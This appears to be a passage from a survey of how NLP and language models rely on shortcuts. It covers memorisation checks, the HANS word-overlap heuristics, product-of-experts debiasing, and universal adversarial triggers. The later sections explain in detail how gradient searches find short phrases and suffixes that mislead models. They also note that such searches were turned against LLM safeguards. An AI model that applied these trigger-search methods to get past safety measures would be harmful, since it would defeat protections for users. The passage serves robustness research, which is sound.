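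OLMo had therefore been trained on far more of ANLI's source text than of MNLI's, yet its performance dropped more on ANLI. Within each dataset, it was also no more robust on items whose premises it had been trained on. Of 80 comparisons between these items and the rest, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected to do so by chance.

These checks would miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy of a benchmark, and finding a premise in the training text does not show that the model memorised its label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the training text to repeat the comparison with them.

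If the shortcut explanation is right, removing text should hurt models less on items that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, unless the removal takes out the words that carry the clues. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "no", "not" and "never", it lost more on the easy items than on the hard ones. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The other five LLMs did not show it consistently on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed.

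### New items that no model had seen

The most direct test uses 368 new items whose premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, neither of which took the test, wrote most of the hypotheses. They wrote some by following MNLI's instructions and examples, and others to avoid known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labeled the results, and the researchers kept only the items on which every label matched the intended one. The final set has 168 items in MNLI style, 148 written to avoid the clues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

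No model could remember these items, so memory predicts no advantage for either style. Shortcuts predict that the MNLI-style items will survive better as long as the small grammatical words are present, and worse once they are gone. The results match the second prediction:

| What remains | R, MNLI style | R, without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

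The order was the same for all eight LLMs in the first row and all seven tested in the second. The reversal rules out a simpler explanation, that MNLI-style items are just easier and LLMs answer them better after any kind of damage. The LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the intact items without clues, so they can draw these inferences when no clue is available. Their success on damaged MNLI items does not show that they fail to understand the intact ones.

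The size of the effect is less certain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two styles differed by only 4 points without nouns (53% and 49%), a small difference for sets of about 150 items. Most items had a single annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the clue-free hypotheses were longer. The MNLI-style items probably also exaggerate MNLI's own artefacts. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on them and 54.3% on MNLI itself, which is consistent with what Proebsting and Poliak found for hypotheses written by LLMs.

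The new items show that the pattern can arise without memorisation, but they cannot rule out that GPT-4o or the other hosted models memorised MNLI. Those models' training data are secret, and their results on MNLI itself did not show the expected difference between easy and hard items.

Background knowledge can also keep accuracy high when the input is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five of the models yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the passages containing the evidence. The models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always answering "yes", so the models had most likely already learned many of the answers.

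## Inference models that judge by shared words

Several of the stress tests suggested that inference models lean towards "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, using pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right by checking only that the words match. The same check gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words as the first premise.

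### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues defined three heuristics, rules that a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean. Under each rule, a premise entails every hypothesis of a certain form.

| Heuristic | Form of the hypothesis | Pair it gets right | Pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
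| Subsequence | Is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

"The actor slept" is a complete clause within its premise, but "the lawyer danced" is not a unit of "The senator near the lawyer danced". In that sentence, "the lawyer" belongs with "near", and "the senator" is the subject of "danced".

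The heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore get all three pairs in the last column wrong, while a model that follows only the constituent heuristic will get just the "if" pair wrong.

### Why MNLI rewards these heuristics

McCoy and colleagues counted how often each heuristic gives the right answer in the MNLI training set. Each row in the table below includes the examples counted in the rows under it.

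| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and still use the overlap heuristic everywhere else.

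These pairs make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, but a looser form of the pattern is common. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found that the odds of entailment are about three times as high when more than half the words of the shorter sentence also occur in the other one. They then had GPT-4o rewrite such pairs to reduce the overlap without changing the correct label. The probability that the trained model gave to "entailment" fell by about 13 points on average, so the model was using the overlap itself and not just something that tends to accompany it. The effect of overlap is probably somewhat smaller than that, since the rewriting often removed other patterns too. A reviewer also found that 5 of 50 rewritten inference pairs had not clearly kept their label.

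### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set of 30,000 pairs called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. One template, "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V" (N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb), produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

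Several controls make the results easier to interpret:

- **Separate groups.** No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is also a subsequence of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is also a constituent. Errors in the lexical overlap group therefore can't come from the narrower heuristics.
- **Plausible sentences.** The nouns and verbs fit together in any order. If the set contained "The book read the student", a model could reject it as absurd without comparing it with the premise.
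- **Familiar verbs.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but only a model that has seen "believed" followed by a clause could know this. Each such verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every construction that HANS requires.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. When the hypothesis does not follow, an MNLI model gets credit for predicting either neutral or contradiction. Merging these two labels before training instead of afterwards made little difference.

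### Four models that almost always answered "entailment"

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The models were Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a tree of each sentence's grammatical structure; and BERT. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50 on HANS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Misleading lexical overlap | Misleading subsequence | Misleading constituent |
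|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT was right on nearly all the entailed pairs in HANS and wrong on most of the others, for an overall score of about 55%. A program that always answered "entailment" would score 50%, so a score near 50% can come from complete reliance on the heuristics rather than from guessing.

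BERT's few successes were uneven. It was right 39% of the time on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, and 0% on misleading passives. Some of its correct answers on conjunctions may reflect a general tendency to reject sentences with "and", since BERT also rejected 23% of the lexical overlap conjunctions that were entailed, a higher share than in any other group of entailed pairs.

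In conditional sentences, BERT correctly treated the clause after "if" or "unless" as possibly untrue about half the time. It always treated the main clause as true, but a sentence such as "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" leaves open whether the doctors resigned.

### How people did

Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 others who got a control question wrong. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. People recruited in the same way as the crowdworkers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. One could therefore object that the models failed because the sentences are confusing.

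The pattern of errors counts against that objection. Crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the others, as we would expect if they sometimes misread a sentence or lost concentration. A reader who followed the heuristics would do much better on the entailed pairs than on the others, as BERT did, with averages of about 97% and 12%.

People could still follow a heuristic on particular constructions even if their overall results are balanced. In a psycholinguistic experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some said that Jerry had played the violin. This error follows the subsequence heuristic, but people make it on a few awkward constructions, whereas the models made it almost everywhere.

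### Architecture or training data

The models might have failed because of their design or because of their training data, MNLI. SPINN's results are some evidence for the first explanation. It learned from the same data as ESIM but did better on misleading subsequences and constituents, so a model that receives the grammatical structure can learn something from MNLI that the others miss. The advantage was small, however, as SPINN scored only 6% and 11% on these cases.

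BERT offers evidence for the second explanation. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Yet it scored 0% on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than BERT's pretraining data, had erased this ability. BERT probably still had the information, but training on MNLI did little to teach it to use that information for inference.

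Pretraining also matters. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned both on MNLI, BERT scored 9.5% on examples with misleading lexical overlap and RoBERTa scored 80.5%. Evidently, a model with more pretraining can learn from MNLI's few exceptions to the shared-word pattern. RoBERTa still scored only 30.2% on misleading subsequences and 40.7% on misleading constituents.

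### Training on examples like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether better training data would help by adding 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size. The pairs used all 30 HANS templates but included none of the test pairs. BERT then scored 100% in every group of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on misleading lexical overlap because its architecture ignores word order, so it can't distinguish sentences that differ only in who paid whom. On MNLI, BERT and ESIM improved by 0.3 points, while SPINN fell by 3.1 and Decomposable Attention by 6.4.

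The models could have achieved these scores by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers retrained each model five times, leaving out a different six templates each time, and tested it on those six. BERT got more than 80% right on 17 of the 30 omitted templates and less than 50% on 12.

In some cases BERT had learned something general, such as how to distinguish adverbs by their meaning. When the training data contained neither of the two adverb templates, it scored 84% on pairs with premises such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors, and 96% on pairs with premises that do entail it because they use words such as "certainly".

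Other good scores are less impressive. The retrained BERT scored 100% on pairs omitted from its retraining in which words such as "unless" introduced the clause. On omitted pairs with words such as "because", where the clause is true, it scored 3%, while the ordinary BERT had scored 100%. The retrained model was apparently rejecting both kinds of clause.

Passives were the clearest failure. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT had always got such pairs right. When McCoy and colleagues left these pairs out of the repair data but kept passives that did not entail their hypotheses, BERT's accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to 0%. When they kept the entailing passives and left out the others, it scored 0% on the others. In both cases BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut from the repair data, that every passive premise has the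 same label.

The repair also helped somewhat when McCoy and colleagues tested it on an existing set of comparison sentences. In this set, for example, "The cat is not nastier than the dog" does not imply "The dog is not nastier than the cat." On the misleading pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones. The benefit may have been mostly limited to short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

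### Equal on MNLI, unequal on HANS

Fine-tuning BERT involves chance, because a random seed sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In three runs by Ravuru and Srivastava, accuracy averaged 84.6% on MNLI, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 9.5% on examples with misleading word overlap, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The models learned MNLI equally well but differed in how much they relied on the overlap heuristic.

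Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the cause in the parameters of BERT models that differed only in their seeds. They mixed the parameters θ of two trained models A and B in varying proportions,

θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

and measured the loss (the quantity that training minimises) of each mixture on MNLI. If the loss stays low for every α, the two models are variants of one solution. If it rises in between, they have settled on separate solutions, like two valleys with a ridge between them.

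The five models that did best on misleading lexical overlap mixed well with one another, and so did the five that did worst. Mixtures of a good model and a bad one generally had a higher loss. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters across all the models. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one take account of grammatical structure and so do better on lexical overlap, but they are more likely to follow the constituent heuristic. A model can therefore score well on one part of HANS and badly on another.

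Longer training may not move a model out of the wrong cluster. On a related task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. A difference between two methods on HANS therefore means little if it comes from one run of each.

### Product of experts

Adding examples like those in HANS requires knowing which constructions cause errors. Debiasing methods instead aim to make better use of existing data. In product of experts, a weak "bias model" accounts for the shortcut during training, so the main model is less likely to learn it. Ravuru and Srivastava trace this use of the method to work from 2019 and 2020.

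1. **Build a bias model.** It sees only superficial features, such as whether most of the words overlap or the hypothesis contains "not". From these it estimates a probability p_b(y | x) for each label y of a pair x.
2. **Combine the models.** The main model, for example BERT, reads the whole pair and gives its own probability p_m(y | x). The method multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

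   p̂(y | x) = p_m(y | x) · p_b(y | x) / Σ p_m(y′ | x) · p_b(y′ | x)

The sum is over all labels y′.
3. **Train on the combined answer.** The loss is −log p̂(y* | x), where y* is the correct label. Training updates only the main model.
4. **Discard the bias model.** At test time, the main model answers alone.

The effect comes from the gradient, which determines how far each example changes the main model. If z_k is the main model's raw score for label k, before the scores become probabilities, then

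∂L/∂z_k = p̂(k | x) − 1 for the correct label, and p̂(k | x) for the others.

Ordinary training uses the same formula with p_m in place of p̂. When the bias model gives the correct label a high probability, p̂ is close to 1, so the gradient is close to zero and the main model learns almost nothing from the example.

To simplify, suppose there are only two labels. The main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the bias model gives entailment 0.9 because the words overlap completely. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 for entailment and 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If the correct label is entailment, the example pushes the entailment score up with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. If the pair is an exception and the correct label is non-entailment, it pushes the non-entailment score up with a strength of 0.9.

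About nine in ten of MNLI's complete-overlap pairs are entailed. In ordinary training, the net push towards entailment would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 per pair, so the model learns that overlap means entailment. With product of experts, the net push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Overlap alone no longer pushes the model either way, so the model can reduce the loss further only by finding what distinguishes the non-entailed pairs from the entailed ones.

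The result depends on what the bias model learns. The main model can still learn any shortcut that the bias model misses, and if the bias model learns genuine evidence, training rewards the main model less for using that evidence.

### Debiasing results in 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o propose superficial features, written as short computer programs, and used statistical tests to reduce the 625 candidates to ten. They then compared product of experts with several other methods that also use only MNLI. The table gives accuracy on HANS in per cent, averaged over three runs.

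| Method | How it works | BERT, all of HANS | BERT, misleading overlap | BERT, misleading subsequence | RoBERTa, all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 74.5 |
| Product of experts | As above | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 78.0 |
| Weighted product of experts | Also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label | 65.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 78.6 |
| SCER | Discourages reliance on an internal signal for negation words | 59.6 | 36.0 | 6.7 | 75.3 |
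| JTT | Trains again with more weight on the first model's errors | 58.2 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 72.5 |
| LEACE | Erases the patterns from the model's internal representation | 57.3 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 71.6 |
| DFR-FT | Fine-tunes on data where each pattern is equally common with every label | 56.8 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 76.7 |

Both versions of product of experts raised BERT's overall score by more than 11 points and lowered its score on the matched half of MNLI by at most 1.2 points. With LEACE, the model did well on misleading pairs but lost about 15 points on MNLI and recognised only 72% of the entailed HANS pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava report that every other method kept accuracy on entailed pairs above 97%, but their overall scores imply lower figures for some methods, about 95% for product of experts and 85% for JTT on BERT.

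The improvement also varied widely between runs. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on examples with misleading word overlap had a standard deviation of 18.9 points over the three runs, about twice that of ordinary training. RoBERTa with ordinary training beat every debiased version of BERT by at least 9 points, so better pretraining helped more than any of these methods.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a model on MNLI pairs rewritten in ways meant to keep their labels, which should teach it to ignore whatever the rewriting changes. Using all 12 kinds of rewriting raised the model's HANS score from 59.0 to 64.7. Methods that picked out the most useful kinds reached at most 62.8.

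Alavi's theory suggests why removing only some shortcuts can be risky. In a simplified model, each cue has a weight, and the answer is correct if the cues for the right label outweigh those against it. Suppose the genuine evidence has a weight of 1, a misleading overlap cue has 1.5, and another shortcut that happens to point to the right label has 1. The total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the answer is correct. If training removes only the helpful shortcut, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes wrong. In the model, removing more shortcuts never worsens results for the worst-performing group of examples, but it can harm other groups along the way. Alavi confirmed most of these predictions in experiments with images, not text.

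### Large language models without fine-tuning

LLMs can score poorly on HANS even without fine-tuning on MNLI. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Its score rose to 60.0% and then 73.2% as the prompt included more examples. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% throughout.

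Small models still do poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 52.3% when given worked examples. The researchers had identified parts of the network that help link distant words in a sentence, such as a question word and its verb. Amplifying their output by half raised the score to 54.9%.

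Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o without worked examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, which is better than the crowdworkers of 2019 (76%) but much worse than the linguists (97%). They also cite an earlier HANS score of 75% for GPT-3.5, and their own BERT models averaged 52% over ten runs. Scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and GPT-4o's result is too old to indicate how they would do.

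GPT-4o's overall score of 82% does not show whether its errors were mostly false entailments, as BERT's were. A second experiment by Min and colleagues shows why the type of error matters. They added a program-generated graph of the two sentences' meaning to each prompt, and GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs of two sentences with the same meaning can look quite different, and they led the model to answer "not entailed" more often. This bias raised the score on HANS, where models have traditionally erred by accepting false entailments, without any sign that the model understood the sentences better.

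## One short phrase that breaks many inputs

If an inference model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise, adding that word to every hypothesis should mislead it on many pairs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build an attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that an attacker adds, unchanged, to every input. Finding one takes a single search, whereas AddAny, which also added gibberish, needed a new search for each paragraph. Once a trigger is found, anyone can paste it into an input without access to the model.

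### The objective and the search

Let t be the trigger, x an input with the correct answer y, and f the model. The attacker wants the t that maximises the average error over a dataset D:

max over t of (1/|D|) · Σ L(y, f(t; x))

Here "t; x" is the trigger followed by the input, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer ỹ, so they minimised the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) instead. For example, ỹ could be "contradiction" and the inputs could be all the entailed pairs in SNLI.

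With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing every replacement for one word of the trigger would take 30,000 runs of the model on each batch of inputs. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by estimating each replacement's effect with a method from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017). *HotFlip* had used the method to find the most damaging character changes in news articles.

The model represents each token as a vector e. If everything else stays fixed, the loss is a function of e, and for a small change

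L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

The gradient ∇L(e) gives the rate at which the loss rises with each component of e. Replacing token a with token b therefore changes the loss by about (e_b − e_a) · ∇L. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and estimating the change for each candidate replacement then takes only a dot product. In HotFlip, each character is a vector of zeros with a single 1, so the estimate is the gradient's component for the new character minus its component for the old one. For a universal trigger, the program averages the gradient over a batch of inputs.

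The numbers in this example are invented. The trigger is currently "the", whose vector is (0, 1). The average loss for the wrong label "contradiction" is 3.5, and the gradient is (−2, 1).

| Candidate | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Estimated new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5.5 |
| cat | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 2.0 |
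| nobody | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.5 |
| zebra | (3, −1) | (3, −2) | −6 − 2 = −8 | −4.5 |

"Zebra" comes first, but its estimated loss is negative, which is impossible for this kind of loss. The estimate extends the slope at "the" in a straight line, while the real loss curves, so the estimate becomes unreliable for words whose vectors are far from that of "the". Wallace and colleagues therefore used it only to shortlist words (40 for SNLI). They then measured the real loss for each word on the list, kept the best and repeated the process on new batches.

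Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) measured the accuracy of the estimate in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They changed one character in every word of German test sentences and compared the estimated increase in a translation model's loss with the actual increase. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the actual increases. Some of the error may come from adding up the estimates for separate words, which ignores how the changes affect one another. This correlation is high enough for shortlisting candidates, but not for choosing the best one from the shortlist.

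### One word in front of the hypothesis

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using ESIM and Decomposable Attention together. They also tested the triggers on a model not used in the search, Decomposable Attention with ELMo, which provides pretrained word vectors that vary with context. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the triggers.

| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | With ELMo |
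|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

Decomposable Attention labelled 99.4% of the entailed pairs as contradictions when the trigger was "nobody", and 98.4% as neutral when it was "championship". The triggers worked about as well on the ELMo model.

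"Nobody" and "sleeping" are also among the annotation artefacts in SNLI. To check how general this is, Wallace and colleagues ranked all words in the hypotheses by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l))]

which is positive when the word w occurs with the label l more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of all words for contradiction, and most other triggers were near the top for the label they induced. The reverse also worked. When the researchers skipped the search and simply took words with very high values for contradiction, "no", "tv" and "naked" each reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailed pairs to below 4%. Counting words in the dataset was thus almost as effective as using the model's gradients.

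Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, searched for triggers on generated word sequences that the model confidently assigned to a label, instead of on SNLI data. Using hypotheses without premises, they found "zebras", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 91% to 0.5%. Triggers found without premises worked about as well as those found with them, as we would expect if the models were reacting to clues in the hypothesis.

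Contradictions were much harder to disturb, and triggers rarely turned any pair into an entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the main clue to entailment is word overlap, which a fixed word can't increase for every premise. They did not test this, but it fits what McCoy and colleagues found with HANS.

### A planted answer in every paragraph

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose one wrong answer for each of four types of question and searched for words to put around it. They placed the resulting trigger, about ten tokens long, at the start of every paragraph. The trigger for "why" questions was "why how ; known because : to kill american people ." They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly the wrong answer they had chosen.

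They searched for triggers on BiDAF and tried them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, a BiDAF with ELMo vectors, and a BiDAF that also reads words letter by letter. The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures in brackets are for the planted answer without the surrounding words.

| Question type | Planted answer | BiDAF | QANet | With ELMo | With letters |
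|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | to kill american people | 31.6 (0.6) | 14.2 (3.2) | 49.7 (12.9) | 20.6 (0.0) |
| Who | donald trump | 48.3 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.5) | 4.2 (1.0) | 15.4 (10.4) |
| When | january 2014 | 44.0 (28.6) | 20.8 (19.2) | 31.4 (26.5) | 18.0 (7.7) |
| Where | new york | 46.7 (16.9) | 9.4 (5.4) | 5.9 (0.6) | 9.4 (0.2) |

The main figures overstate how well the triggers transfer to other models. On "when" questions, for example, the trigger misled QANet 20.8% of the time, but the date alone did so 19.2% of the time. Searching for triggers on two BiDAF models at once, each trained from a different random seed, usually improved transfer. The new "where" trigger misled the ELMo model 30.7% of the time, up from 5.9% for the original trigger.

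The study's best-known figure, that 72% of "why" questions received the planted answer, is for the ELMo model, not BiDAF. It was measured after the researchers removed tokens from the trigger one at a time and queried the ELMo model to see which version worked best.

### What the SQuAD models were matching

The type of answer partly explains why the trigger works. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". A bare "who?" has no wrong answer, as with the reduced questions of Feng and colleagues, but the paragraphs often contain other names, and the model always chose the one in the trigger. With full questions it did so less than half the time, so the rest of the question gave some protection.

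The words around the planted answer matter more than the answer. With "donald trump" replaced by "jeff dean", the same trigger still succeeded 40.8% of the time, and replacing "new york" with "los angeles" raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

Some of these neighbours are typical of SQuAD, where "because" is the word most strongly associated with the position just before the answer to a "why" question. Other trigger words never occur near such answers. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers from the most strongly associated words, and the best of 20 attempts for each question type misled BiDAF on 0% of "why" questions and 25.5% of "who" questions. Words chosen by counting had worked almost as well as the search on SNLI, but on SQuAD they did little better than the planted answer alone, so simple word associations explain only part of the effect.

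Word order also mattered, most of all for "why" questions. Shuffling the trigger words before the answer reduced the average success rate for these questions from 31.6% to 1.7%. Moving the "why" trigger to the end of the paragraph raised the rate to 37.4%, but the other triggers were less effective there.

### Whether nonsense is a fair test

On SNLI, many of the predictions scored as wrong may be right. If "nobody" is put in front of "There are animals outdoors", a reader could take the result as a denial, and a premise that entails the original sentence contradicts its denial. Wallace and colleagues don't report checking the altered pairs with human readers, so the near-zero accuracies don't show how often the models were wrong.

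Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied this problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. They attacked RoBERTa, and 8 of the 18 strongest triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". On supported claims, triggers chosen to make the model predict "refuted" lowered its F1 from 0.94 to 0.06 on average. When the search also had to keep the claim's meaning similar, F1 fell only to 0.70. Most of the original effect therefore depended on triggers that could change the meaning, but the model was still vulnerable under the stricter search.

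A fluent trigger can still change the correct answer. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used a text generator to find more natural phrases. Placing "Some black women taking the photo last month" before the hypothesis reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.8% to zero. But the phrase adds a claim that few premises would support, so "neutral" is often a reasonable answer. People judged 44% of the texts with such triggers natural, compared with 23% for Wallace and colleagues' triggers and 83% for unaltered text. They judged only whether the text sounded natural, not which label was correct.

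The same objection applies to some attacks on sentiment classifiers, which label film reviews as positive or negative. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, allowed words that express sentiment and found the phrase "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who read that at the start of a review might well call the review negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded such words, and their phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" still reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

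The SQuAD triggers are a fairer test. A garbled string about New York leaves the correct answer in the paragraph and contains no claim that the event in the question happened in New York. Such strings were absent from the training data, which helps explain the mistake, but a person who understood the question would still skip them. Even so, success rates from a search for the worst phrase are a poor measure of how well a model answers questions about ordinary paragraphs. The triggers are more useful for finding which cues a model relies on, because a phrase that works on hundreds of paragraphs can't depend on an oddity in one of them.

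### Triggers after 2019

Pretrained classifiers have the same weakness. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a five-token trigger reduced the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a 2026 commercial model that returns probabilities for a developer's answer options instead of writing text. They found one short suffix for each of nine datasets, and the suffixes reversed Jev's correct answers on 114 of 264 new documents, while a neutral note reversed none.

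These phrases transfer unevenly to new prompts and other models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix designed to make Gemma 2 2B reply in German worked on 90% of the prompts used to find it and 73% of new ones. On Gemma 2 9B, it worked on only 5% of the original prompts. A similar suffix for Qwen3 1.7B worked 95% of the time on that model and 60% of the time on a larger Qwen3 model.

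Later work also used gradient search against the safeguards of LLMs, as Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They themselves studied ordinary mistakes in mathematics. They searched for sentences that mislead DeepSeek V3 and added three of them to 225 problems for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. One was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." R1's error rate was 1.5% without the added sentences. It was 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

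As with AddSent, taking the worst of several attempts exaggerates the effect. Three independent attempts with harmless sentences would already give an error rate of about 4.4%. Individually, the three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The second, which had no effect on R1, appears to be the sentence about cats. The third is a question about whether the answer could be around some number, so it is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant remark.

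Training on triggers helps only partly. Arockiaraj and colleagues generated new triggers after each round of training and added them to the data, which raised their classifier's accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. Adversarial training against HotFlip's character changes reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary news articles. The attack used in testing searched more thoroughly than the one used in training, which may explain why so many attempts still succeeded.

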